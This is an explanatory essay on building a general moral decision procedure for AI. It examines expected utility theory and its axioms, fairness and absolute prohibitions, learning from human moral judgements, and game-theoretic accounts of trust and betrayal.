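# Expected utility maximisation and learning from human-labelled examples as routes to a general moral decision procedure for AI

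## What is a general moral decision procedure for AI, and which two routes lead to one?

A moral decision procedure for AI is a method that an AI system can run to work out, from a description of a choice, which acts are right, wrong or better than others. A general procedure would work in any domain, so the same method would serve a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, a program that matches kidney donors with patients, and a household robot that could help a stranger only by neglecting its owner's errand. The search for such methods is part of machine ethics, which Allen, Wallach and Smit described in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) as an emerging field aimed at building moral decision-making into computers and robots.

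AI already has a general procedure for making choices, which is to maximise expected utility. Much of the appeal of a moral counterpart comes from how well this single principle has worked.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The utilities come from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For an act *A*,

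$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where *O* is the set of outcomes, *P<sub>A</sub>(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *A*, and *U(o)* is the utility of *o*. The principle is to choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The recommended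 choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on their ranking. A designer who is sure that keeping a promise is better than breaking it must still decide how much better.

The same formula works for a delivery robot as for a walker deciding about an umbrella, once the designer has supplied the inputs. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists these in its section *One-Off Decisions*: the actions open to the agent, a probability distribution over the outcomes of each, and the utilities. For decisions that unfold over time, AI researchers use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to new states with certain probabilities and rewards add up along the way. In the partially observable version (POMDP), the agent cannot directly see which state it is in. Solving either kind means finding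 a good policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Someone who invents a faster algorithm for finding policies improves every application that fits the model, without needing to know anything about those applications.

Expected utility maximisation is general because it leaves open what to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values and preferences are appropriate. In *Rational Decisions*, a lecture for an AI course at Berkeley, Russell and Song state the principle and then ask where utilities come from. The theory requires neither selfishness nor generosity, so a utility function can rank a gift to charity above or below a lavish dinner.

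### The question of 2017

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) asked, roughly, whether there could be a general method for moral choice or whether each application would need its own ad hoc rules. They held that expected utility maximisation is not enough by itself, since most people also judge acts by rights, roles, intentions and past events. They allowed that special-purpose solutions might be enough for cars or kidney exchange, but argued that a general framework would be needed in the long run, as AI systems faced moral choices in a wider variety of settings.

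In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the technical literature, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) reported that AI researchers largely agreed in preferring general frameworks to ad hoc rules. Their agreement that a general framework would be desirable is no evidence that one exists.

Conitzer and colleagues say that a usable moral theory must specify which particular actions are right or wrong across a wide range of situations, preferably in quantitative terms. The agent also needs a language for describing the structure of an action and its morally relevant features (properties such as harm, consent or a promise that bear on whether the act is right), together with rules for how those features interact. The paper outlines a research programme in about four pages, in the "blue sky" track of a large AI conference, and reports no new experiment. It sketches two ways to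 get such a theory.

One route is to extend game theory, the mathematics of situations in which several parties with different interests affect one another. A game-theoretic description sets out who can act at each point and how well off everyone ends up. A solution concept is a rule for deciding which choices count as the game's solution. The standard solution concepts assume that each party pursues only its own utility, and they give morally wrong answers in cases such as the trust game, where one player hands over money in the hope of a fair return. Conitzer and colleagues wanted new solution concepts in which what a player ought to do can depend on what another player has already done for him.

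The other route is to learn from people's judgements. Researchers assemble moral dilemmas, ask people to judge them, describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, and train a model to reproduce the judgements and extend them to new cases. Unlike the game-theoretic route, where a person writes down the moral idea and the computer works out what follows from it, this one has people supply only verdicts and a list of features that might matter, and the computer looks for the pattern.

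### Learning from labelled cases

The learning route uses supervised learning. A labelled example is a case paired with a person's answer to it, such as "morally wrong". An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit most of the labels in a collection of these examples, the training set. Researchers then measure how often the model agrees with the labels in a test set, which they keep out of training because a model could get every training case right just by memorising it.

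Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues give a toy example of the learning route in their slides for *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. It has eight cases, apparently applicants for something like a loan, each with six yes-or-no attributes and a label of yes or no. A decision tree, a branching series of questions, sorts all eight correctly by checking for an address, then a criminal record and then, in some cases, an income. But a simpler rule that accepts anyone with an income and no criminal record also fits all eight. The two give different answers for an applicant with no address, no record and no income, whom the tree accepts and the simpler rule rejects. No case in the training set settles which answer is right. The team lists how to generalise among its worries about the learning route, and the example shows why that worry remains even when a rule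 matches every label.

The team's early results on real judgements were modest. *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, reported that the best model predicted people's ratings of wrongness 55% of the time. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A model that always gave the most common rating would do at least that well and probably better, so the best model's advantage over this simple method is likely smaller than the gap between 20% and 55%.

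### Joining the two

Conitzer and colleagues called the routes "potentially complementary" and proposed two ways to combine them. One is to use the verdict of a moral game-theoretic solution concept as an input feature for the learned model. For example, if a solution concept for betrayal classifies an act as "wrong", that verdict is added to the description of the case, alongside features such as harm or fault, and the model learns from people's labels how much weight to give it. The solution concept therefore doesn't have to capture all of morality, which no existing one comes close to doing. However, somebody must first write the case out as a game, and many moral situations have no obvious list of moves and payoffs.

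The other proposal uses the learned model to refine the solution concept. Where the two disagree, the disagreement can show which moral considerations the concept leaves out. If people consistently condemn an act that the concept permits, and the model traces the difference to a feature the game doesn't represent, the concept's designers can consider adding that feature. This seems right, but a disagreement can also mean that the people were wrong or careless, and the proposal offers no way to tell which explanation is correct. Conitzer and colleagues expected that a good learning algorithm might reject some of the labels it was trained on. Someone then has to decide in each case whether to revise the theory or reject the data.

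### Top-down and bottom-up

Machine ethics already had a similar distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches, which Conitzer and colleagues mentioned in a parenthesis. Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in *Artificial Morality* (2005), and Wallach and Allen kept the division in their book *Moral Machines*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, top-down approaches program an ethical theory directly into the machine, bottom-up approaches use artificial evolution or machine learning, and hybrids mix the two.

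Both approaches had known weaknesses before 2017. Allen and colleagues wrote that the principles philosophers propose for the top-down approach often recommend incompatible acts or fail to recommend any, and that some look impossible to compute because an action's consequences have no end. They also observed that raising a machine the way people raise children would rely on a process that isn't very reliable with children. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen described moral agency as a hybrid of both processes, which often run on different time scales.

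The game-theoretic route fits only loosely under top-down approaches, and the learning route only loosely under bottom-up ones. A moral solution concept is a piece of mathematics that captures one moral idea, not an ethical theory like Kant's or Bentham's. The 2017 team also planned to revise theirs in light of experiments with human players, rather than impose a theory from above. Earlier, Wallach (2007) had listed game theorists among the inspirations for bottom-up work, because they suggested that evolution has hard-wired some of our moral propensities and that engineers might evolve them again in artificial agents.

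The learning route doesn't fit neatly into the bottom-up category either. Its features come partly from moral philosophy and moral psychology, so theory influences the method before training begins. "Bottom-up" in its older sense also covers far more than learning from labelled examples. The older and newer hybrids differ too. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of Wallach and Allen's book, proposes combining the approaches through Aristotle's virtues, whereas in the 2017 proposals two computational tools exchange outputs and corrections.

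Work on language models still uses this vocabulary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the same three headings, and its bottom-up example is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgement. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) repeats the criticisms that bottom-up models lack a transparent justification and that some hybrids combine the rigidity of one approach with the opacity of the other. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* instead describes a continuum from wholly imposed to wholly inferred morality, which may be more useful here. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, is at the inferred end, and both of the 2017 routes fall between the two ends.

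### Predicting, being acceptable, being right

A researcher may want a machine to predict people's moral judgements, to act in ways people accept, or to act rightly. Discussions of machine morality often treat these goals as one, but each requires different evidence of success.

Prediction has the clearest test, which is whether the model's output agrees with judgements it was not trained on. In an interview quoted by Kumar, Conitzer said that if a computer became very good at predicting what people decide in ethical situations, it could make those decisions itself. But he saw a problem with moving from predicting to deciding, and said that the same tests a hundred years earlier would have drawn much more racist and sexist answers. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would have made bad moral decisions.

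The aims also conflict over framing, because people answer the same dilemma differently when the wording or order of questions changes. Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that a system meant to mirror or predict human judgement would need to reproduce these shifts, while one meant to make coherent judgements might have to avoid them.

Much early machine ethics aimed for acceptable behaviour. Allen and colleagues wanted artificial agents to act "as if they are moral agents", which let them postpone the question of whether a machine could really be one. One proposed measure was a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of a human's action and a machine's action. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Allen and colleagues noted the objection that being indistinguishable from humans may be too low a standard.

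There is also some reason to doubt that moral considerations determine whether people accept decisions made by machines. When Conitzer's team asked people whether they would want a computer to make decisions such as guiding military drones or assigning donated kidneys, the answers seemed to depend mainly on how capable people thought humans and computers were at complicated tasks, not on worries about fairness or harm. These preliminary findings concern who should decide rather than what the decision should be, so willingness to let a machine decide does not show that people endorse its decisions.

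There is no agreed test for whether an action is right. A common worry, which Conitzer and colleagues credit to Chaudhuri and Vardi, is that a machine trained on human judgements can at best be as moral as humans are. Conitzer and colleagues reply that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes and so produce better judgements than any one person's. They add that machine learning may find general principles that nobody had noticed, which people could then use to improve their own intuitions. The first reply works for mistakes that vary from person to person, but not for those that most of the judges share, such as the prejudices in Conitzer's own example. The second requires people to recognise a better principle when a machine shows them one, even where it contradicts the labels they gave.

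## Why is maximising expected utility not enough for moral choice?

Conitzer and colleagues' complaint about expected utility could mean two things. One is that the principle is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which utilities an agent should have. The other is that its form is wrong, so that no choice of utilities would make a maximiser act on certain reasonable moral views. A designer can solve the first problem by keeping the principle and getting the utilities from somewhere else, but better utilities won't solve the second.

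### What the principle leaves open

Consequentialists hold that the goodness of results is what matters most basically in morality. *Consequentialism* (2020), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, points out that anyone who thinks morality involves promoting good consequences needs a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Expected utility theory doesn't contain one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick understood utility as pleasure or happiness, while most decision theorists today understand it as a measure of preference, and John Broome as a measure of how good outcomes objectively are.

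The theory also does not specify whose interests count. According to Slavkovik's (2022) tutorial on machine ethics, *Automating Moral Reasoning*, ordinary decision-making considers only the objectives, preferences and constraints of the agent who decides, while moral decision-making must also consider those of others. In her example, someone choosing a meal strongly prefers meat to tofu but ranks the vegan dishes higher to spare animals suffering, a change that expected utility theory gives no reason to make.

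Suppose the designer decides to count everyone's interests by adding up their utilities. Alice and Bob both want the only free concert ticket, which would raise Alice's utility by 10 and Bob's by 8, so giving it to Alice produces the higher total. But if utilities measure preferences, doubling all of Bob's utilities represents his preferences equally well. The ticket would then raise his utility by 16, and giving it to him would produce the higher total. Their preferences don't determine which scale to use for Bob. Someone has to judge how to compare the two people, and that judgement is partly moral.

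The principle of maximising expected utility doesn't specify which utilities to assign to outcomes, and its defenders hardly deny this. It is harder to establish whether the form of the principle is also at fault, and doing so requires stating that form exactly.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences an agent can have and still count as an expected utility maximiser. Their theorem is about lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Write {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*B*} for a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise. Write *A* ≼ *B* when the agent finds *B* at least as good as *A*, and *A* ∼ *B* when it finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the axioms as follows:

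- Completeness: for any *A* and *B*, either *A* ≼ *B* or *B* ≼ *A*.
- Transitivity: if *A* ≼ *B* and *B* ≼ *C*, then *A* ≼ *C*.
- Continuity: if *A* ≼ *B* ≼ *C*, then there is some probability *p* for which {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} ∼ *B*.
- Independence: if *A* ≼ *B*, then for any *C* and any *p*, {*pA*, (1 − *p*)*C*} ≼ {*pB*, (1 − *p*)*C*}.

Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that risks it, however small the risk and however good the possible gain. Independence means that if two lotteries have the same chance of *C*, *C* does not affect which is better.

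According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so *aU* + *b* represents the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*.

The proof also shows how to measure utilities. Suppose a designer thinks the worst outcome for a pedestrian is death, the next worst is losing a leg, and the best is escaping unhurt. The designer gives death a utility of 0 and escape a utility of 1. If the designer finds the certain loss of a leg exactly as bad as a lottery with a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of escape, then losing a leg has a utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Anyone with settled preferences over gambles can use this method to work out how much better one outcome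 is than another.

However, the theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. The usual argument that they should satisfy Transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers *B* to *A*, *C* to *B* and *A* to *C* will swap *A* for *B*, then *B* for *C*, then pay a little to swap *C* for *A*, ending up with the original item and less money. Completeness is harder to defend. It isn't obvious that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Some decision theorists represent an agent who can't compare them by a set of utility functions instead of one. Under a rule due to Isaac Levi, the agent may then choose any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one of these functions, so the procedure can return several acceptable acts and no way to choose between them.

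The theorem also doesn't show that agents who maximise expected utility are moral. An agent that prefers more suffering to less can satisfy all four axioms. The utilities may not even be the agent's reasons for its choices, since critics including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda have pointed out that being representable as having a utility function is not the same as having one. The theorem does make the complaint about form testable. A moral view fits the form if its ranking of risky acts satisfies the axioms, so a view that doesn't fit must violate at least one of them.

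### Killing one patient to save five

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate a problem with simple consequentialist frameworks using the case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save other people. Most people think this is wrong even when it would save five. If utility is the number of these six patients who survive, killing scores 5 and refraining scores 1, so a utility maximiser would kill the healthy patient.

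We can easily choose utilities that give the common verdict. If we subtract a penalty *k* from any outcome in which the surgeon has killed someone, killing scores 5 − *k* and refraining still scores 1, so the surgeon refrains whenever *k* is greater than 4. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, so the case counts against maximising the number of survivors but not against maximising expected utility.

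With *k* = 4.5, the surgeon refuses to kill one patient to save five but kills one to save six, since 6 − 4.5 is more than 1. Someone who thinks that saving enough lives can justify a killing will accept some threshold, but will want it to be much higher. To rule out killing one person to save a million, *k* must be more than 999,999. But if a penalty of a million applies to every death the agent causes, the agent will also refuse to send an ambulance on a trip that is certain to save one patient and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. The expected loss from hitting the pedestrian is about 10 lives' worth of utility, which outweighs the one life saved.

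The designer could apply the penalty only to intentional killings, which would let the ambulance go. The utility function would then have to depend on the agent's intentions as well as on who lives and who dies.

The utility function must also take account of who does the killing. Suppose the surgeon could stop two colleagues from each killing a patient, but only by killing one patient himself. If killings by anyone incur the penalty, he should kill, because one penalty is better than two. People who think it wrong to kill one patient to save five mostly think it wrong here as well. To match that judgement, the penalty must apply only to the agent's own killings, so the three surgeons have different utility functions, each giving special weight to what that surgeon does. If it is also wrong for the surgeon to kill one patient today to stop himself from killing two tomorrow, the penalty must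 also depend on when the killing happens.

None of this conflicts with the axioms. But what started as a count of survivors now includes intention, agency and time, and could also include the other considerations that Conitzer and colleagues list, such as the patient's rights and the doctor's role. The designer has had to know the right verdict at every step in order to choose the utilities that produce it.

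### One kidney and two equal claims

Fairness raises a different difficulty. John Harsanyi had applied expected utility theory to the welfare of a whole society. Diamond (1967) replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the theory cannot account for the value of giving people a fair chance.

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bea, with equally strong claims to it. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than just giving the kidney to Ann. If the claims are equal, the outcomes "Ann gets it" and "Bea gets it" should have the same utility, say 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as giving the kidney to Ann. More generally, if the two outcomes have utilities *x* and *y*, the toss has expected utility (*x* + *y*)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two.

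The axiom responsible is Independence. Call the two outcomes *A* and *B*, and suppose *A* ∼ *B*. Now mix each of them half and half with *B*. Independence requires

$$\{\tfrac{1}{2}A,\ \tfrac{1}{2}B\} \sim \{\tfrac{1}{2}B,\ \tfrac{1}{2}B\}$$

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is *B*, so an agent that strictly prefers the toss to giving Bea the kidney violates the axiom.

A defender of Independence can reply that the agent may toss the coin, since tossing it is tied for best, and that a designer can add a rule to settle all ties by lottery. This works only for exact ties. If Ann's expected benefit is 1 and Bea's is 0.99, the toss has an expected benefit of 0.995, so a maximiser gives Ann the kidney every time. A tie-breaking rule would not help a hospital that thought this difference too small to decide who lives.

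Another reply is that lotteries are valuable only for their effects: they prevent favouritism and reassure the loser that nobody was biased against her. On this view, if everyone knew that the official had no bias, tossing a coin would serve no purpose. Some people will find this convincing. Others will think that Bea has a complaint if she never had a chance, even if the official was perfectly impartial, and these people understand the axiom but reject it.

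Alternatively, the designer could describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because an official picked her" can be different outcomes, worth perhaps 1.2 and 1. The toss then scores 1.2, and Independence no longer rules out preferring it, because it leads to different outcomes from the direct gift. The added detail also explains why the hospital should not toss again after Ann wins, since a second toss would add no further fairness.

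The more detailed description is hard to reconcile with the original theorem, which assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes. One such lottery gives "Ann wins the kidney in a fair toss" with certainty, but if Ann is certain to win, the toss isn't fair. Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require preferences over options that make no sense. But in his version, an agent's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities.

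Some decision theorists have given up Independence to allow for caution about risk, but their theories don't automatically allow for fairness. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets an agent care more about the worse results of a gamble than their probabilities alone would justify. But neither result of the toss is worse, since Ann's getting the kidney is as good as Bea's getting it, so the toss is still only as good as giving the kidney directly. Bottomley and Williamson's alternative theory explicitly requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent about randomising between them, and Diamond's example calls precisely that requirement into question.

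### Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

Some people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever is at stake. No finite penalty can express this, because saving enough lives would always outweigh it. One way to avoid this is to make the penalty infinite. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes this approach for an absolute ban on lying, where each agent gives her own lies infinite disvalue. Under uncertainty, however, an infinite penalty makes different risks count as equally bad. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinitely bad outcome has an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does a 50% chance, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer act.

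Lexical priority solves this problem. The agent first compares acts by their probability of killing an innocent person, and considers everything else only when those probabilities are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The agent therefore chooses the safer act. But this ranking violates Continuity. Let *A* be the outcome in which the agent kills an innocent person, *B* the status quo and *C* a cure for a thousand patients. A lottery between *A* and *C* is worse than *B* if it carries any chance of *A*, and better than *B* otherwise. Continuity requires some probability at which the lottery is exactly as good as *B*. No such probability exists, so no utility function that gives each outcome a single real number can represent this view.

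This lexical ranking also has a practical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very many acts have some small chance of killing an innocent person. An agent with this ranking would let a thousand patients go untreated to reduce that chance by one in a billion. People's ordinary behaviour is much closer to what Continuity requires. They say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they will cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 note.

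One compromise is to apply the prohibition on killing innocent people only when the probability of breaking it is high enough. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that this leads to conflicting verdicts. They considered a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save the ten is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, shooting him would kill an innocent man.

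To see the conflict, suppose that the limit is 10%, and that there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an 8% chance of being innocent. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Shooting either skier is within the limit. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that shooting both will kill at least one innocent person is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^2 = 0.1536$$

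or about 15%, which is over the limit. If saving ten lives is required whenever the prohibition doesn't apply, the agent must shoot the skier on one slope, must shoot the skier on the other, and must not shoot both. No course of action satisfies all of these verdicts.

Lowering the limit only reduces the number of acts needed to reach it. If each trip by a self-driving car had a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, a fleet would pass the 10% limit after about 105,000 trips. Running the fleet would then be impermissible, even though each trip would be permissible by itself. Expected utility avoids this problem because expected losses add up. Two acts that each carry an expected loss of 0.08 lives carry a combined expected loss of 0.16, which the agent can weigh against the twenty lives it would save.

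Defenders of constraints have replied that the prohibition protects individuals, so the agent should not combine risks to different people. Each skier faces only an 8% chance of being wrongly shot and nobody faces 15%, so the agent may shoot both. On this view, the 15% total is calculated correctly but is morally irrelevant. The reply fits the idea behind many constraints, that each person has a separate claim against being killed. It has an uncomfortable result for the fleet, though, because the prohibition would never apply to a company that spread tiny risks over so many people that it was practically certain to kill somebody.

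Other defenders keep lexical priority and accept that Continuity fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) defend such a theory to make the precautionary principle exact for choices that risk a catastrophe. Stefánsson (2024) objected that the theory becomes extremely sensitive to trivial differences when the harm to be avoided comes in degrees, as in public health, and Steel, Bartha and DesRoches have since responded. Absolutist theories may also just be unfinished, since any mature moral theory needs an account of how to rank acts under risk, and many philosophers worked theirs out for cases where the facts are known. But a designer can't run an unfinished theory, and the difficulties above suggest that finishing it will mean giving up something that made the prohibition seem absolute.

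### Consequentialising

Including more in the description of the outcome resolved both the surgeon case and the kidney case. Some philosophers believe that this works for moral theories in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing*, to consequentialise a theory is to rank outcomes so that requiring agents to bring about the best outcome they can gives the same verdicts as the theory, or nearly the same.

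Suppose a theory forbids breaking a promise to make people slightly happier. The consequentialiser includes the broken promise in the outcome and ranks "I keep my promise and total happiness is 10" above "I break it and total happiness is 11", so an agent that produces the higher-ranked outcome keeps the promise. The ranking can depend on whose promise it is, whether the agent did something or merely allowed it, and what other people did earlier. It seems odd to say that bringing about the best available outcome could be wrong, but utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, gives verdicts that many people can't accept. Consequentialising is meant to avoid those verdicts while keeping the plausible idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome.

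James Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) states the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, which says that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about the status of every act. Douglas Portmore defends a similar claim for any remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory, and extends it to every possible world. If Dreier and Portmore are right, consequentialists and their opponents differ only in how they explain the verdicts.

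Even if every plausible view corresponds to some ranking of outcomes, some views may not correspond to an expected utility function. An agent can always pick the top-ranked act under the lexical ranking from the previous section, but that ranking has no real-valued utility function because it violates Continuity. An AI system that runs on expected utilities needs each view to correspond to an expected utility function, and consequentialising doesn't guarantee that.

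In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that the weaker result fails too. Consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory were a version of it, so he starts from the commitment to maximise the good and defines consequentialism by three conditions, which are agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance. He then shows that several sorts of theory don't fit this definition.

Agent neutrality requires the same ranking of outcomes for everyone. A theory that forbids each surgeon to kill, even to prevent two killings by colleagues, violates this requirement. Dreier and Portmore would not object, because they allow rankings to differ between agents. The disagreement is partly about what to call "consequentialism". A designer can ignore this disagreement, because a robot's utility function can refer to the robot's own acts.

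The exclusion of moral dilemmas matters more for a machine. Some theories imply that a person who has made two promises and can keep only one will act wrongly whatever she does. Maximising expected utility over a finite list of options can't produce this verdict, because at least one option always has the highest expected utility. The designer also can't label every act with a negative utility wrong, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding a large enough constant to all the utilities would remove the negative numbers without changing any choice.

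Dominance is a technical consistency condition, roughly that a single ranking could produce the verdicts in all the different choices. The ordinary view of kidney donation shows how a theory can fail to have such a ranking. Most people think that a healthy person may give a kidney to a stranger and may also decline. If both are permissible, a maximiser must rank them equally. Suppose a different surgical technique, no harder on the donor, would give the recipient an extra year of life. Declining is still permissible, so it must also rank equally with this better donation, which means the two donations must rank equally with each other. But a donor choosing between the techniques should surely choose the one that gives the extra year.

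Portmore and Seth Lazar have each proposed ways around this that rank acts morally and account separately for their costs to the agent. An act that is morally second best can then be permissible if the best one would demand too much. This may well describe ordinary morality better, and a computer could apply it. But the procedure also needs a rule for when personal cost excuses someone from doing the best act, so choosing the act with the highest score is no longer enough.

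### How much work the description does

Another objection to consequentialising is that it is too easy. If an agent's choices appear to violate an axiom, a defender can always divide the outcomes more finely until the violation disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if this were always allowed, expected utility theory would be effectively vacuous as a standard of rationality, because no pattern of choices could violate it.

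Some defenders accept this and treat the theory as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a test the agent might fail. Others limit which distinctions count. The designer may distinguish winning a kidney in a fair toss from receiving it as a favour, because a reasonable person could care about the difference, but may not distinguish getting it on a Tuesday from getting it on a Wednesday if nothing else depends on the day. Such limits restore some of the axioms' force, but setting them requires a moral judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about.

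Using a consequentialised theory to make decisions raises a similar problem. To build the ranking for the promise, the consequentialiser already had to know that breaking it was wrong. A utility function based on that ranking reproduces the original theory's verdicts, but it gives no independent guidance where that theory is unclear, for instance on whether a promise to someone who has since died is still binding.

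The utility function is still useful. Once the designer has fixed the utilities from a limited number of comparisons, the formula ranks every gamble over the same outcomes, including gambles that nobody has thought about. Someone who judges that a lost leg has a utility of 0.9 on the earlier scale is committed to a view about every mixture of death, injury and escape. This would greatly help an AI system that constantly faces new combinations of risks. But the benefit depends on Independence and Continuity, so the formula is least trustworthy for moral views that conflict with them.

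Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework that, in Slavkovik's summary, represents a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. A designer still has to answer the same moral questions, but the framework makes them explicit and separates them from the arithmetic.

Conitzer and colleagues are right that expected utility alone is not enough, mainly because it has to be given most of what people want a moral theory to provide. Somebody has to decide what counts as a killing, whether a fair chance has value, and how many lives would justify breaking a rule. The objection to its form is narrower, because a designer can keep expected utility as the last step of the procedure if they think every moral consideration can be outweighed and are willing to describe outcomes in enough detail. Better utilities are not enough if the designer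 wants a prohibition to hold whatever the odds, or wants the machine to tell a wrong act from one that is merely second best.

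## Can game theory be extended so that its solutions respect moral reasons?

The trust game is the standard simple example of a choice where what one player ought to do depends on what the other has already done.

### The trust game

In Conitzer and colleagues' version of the trust game, player 1 has $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of that money to player 1. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 receives $150. If player 2 then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125 and player 2 with $75.

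Game theorists draw this as a game tree (the "extensive form"). One player chooses at each branching point, each branch is an action, and each end point, or leaf, lists what every player receives. To keep the tree small, Conitzer and colleagues let player 1 give only multiples of $50 and player 2 return only multiples of $100.

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 then holds | Possible payoffs (player 1, player 2) |
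|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | (100, 0) |
| $50 | $150 | (50, 150) or (150, 50) |
| $100 | $300 | (0, 300), (100, 200), (200, 100) or (300, 0) |

The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which starts with the last decisions and works towards the first. Suppose each player cares only about their own money. Player 2 keeps everything he gets, since $150 is more than $50 and $300 is more than any smaller amount. Player 1 can work out that giving $50 would leave her with $50 and giving $100 would leave her with nothing, so she gives nothing and the game ends at (100, 0). Both players would have preferred (150, 50).

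This solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own plan. It is also subgame perfect, because the same holds from every later point in the tree, including points the players never reach.

Real people play differently. Conitzer and colleagues report that subjects in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's 1995 experiment generally gave money in both roles. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from Van Leeuwen and Alger for a simpler version, in which the first player either invests or doesn't and the second either returns a share or keeps everything. On average over six sets of payoffs, 44% of 112 people invested and 33% chose to return money if the other player invested.

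The game is so simple that Conitzer and colleagues doubt people depart from the selfish solution because they can't work it out. They think many people believe it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything, and that player 1 expects player 2 to act on that belief. The later figures only partly fit this explanation. Two-thirds of the subjects chose to keep the money, and we can't tell from their choices how many thought it was wrong.

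### Why altruism does not capture betrayal

An obvious fix is to let the players care about each other. Suppose player 2 values each dollar that player 1 receives at *w* times a dollar of his own. After a gift of $50, keeping everything is worth 150 + 50*w* to him and returning $100 is worth 50 + 150*w*, so he returns the money only if *w* is greater than 1. But an altruist of this kind returns everything he holds, even $300, if *w* is greater than 1, and nothing if *w* is less than 1.

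A subtler utility function, perhaps one that penalises unequal payoffs, can produce intermediate amounts of sharing. But it still can't represent betrayal if it depends only on the final amounts of money. Suppose player 1 makes no choice, and a computer takes $50 from her and gives player 2 the usual $150. He faces the same pair of payoffs as before, (50, 150) and (150, 50), so he must make the same choice. Yet many people would call keeping the money a betrayal if she had trusted him with it, but at worst ungenerous if the computer had taken it.

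Conitzer and colleagues say, roughly, that I betray another agent when she knowingly puts me in a position where I can either benefit us both or benefit myself even more while significantly hurting her, and I do the latter. Her earlier choice is part of what makes my act wrong. *Epistemic Conditions and Social Preferences in Trust Games* makes a related criticism of altruism models, which treat preferences over payoffs as separate from how those payoffs were reached and what alternatives were available along the way.

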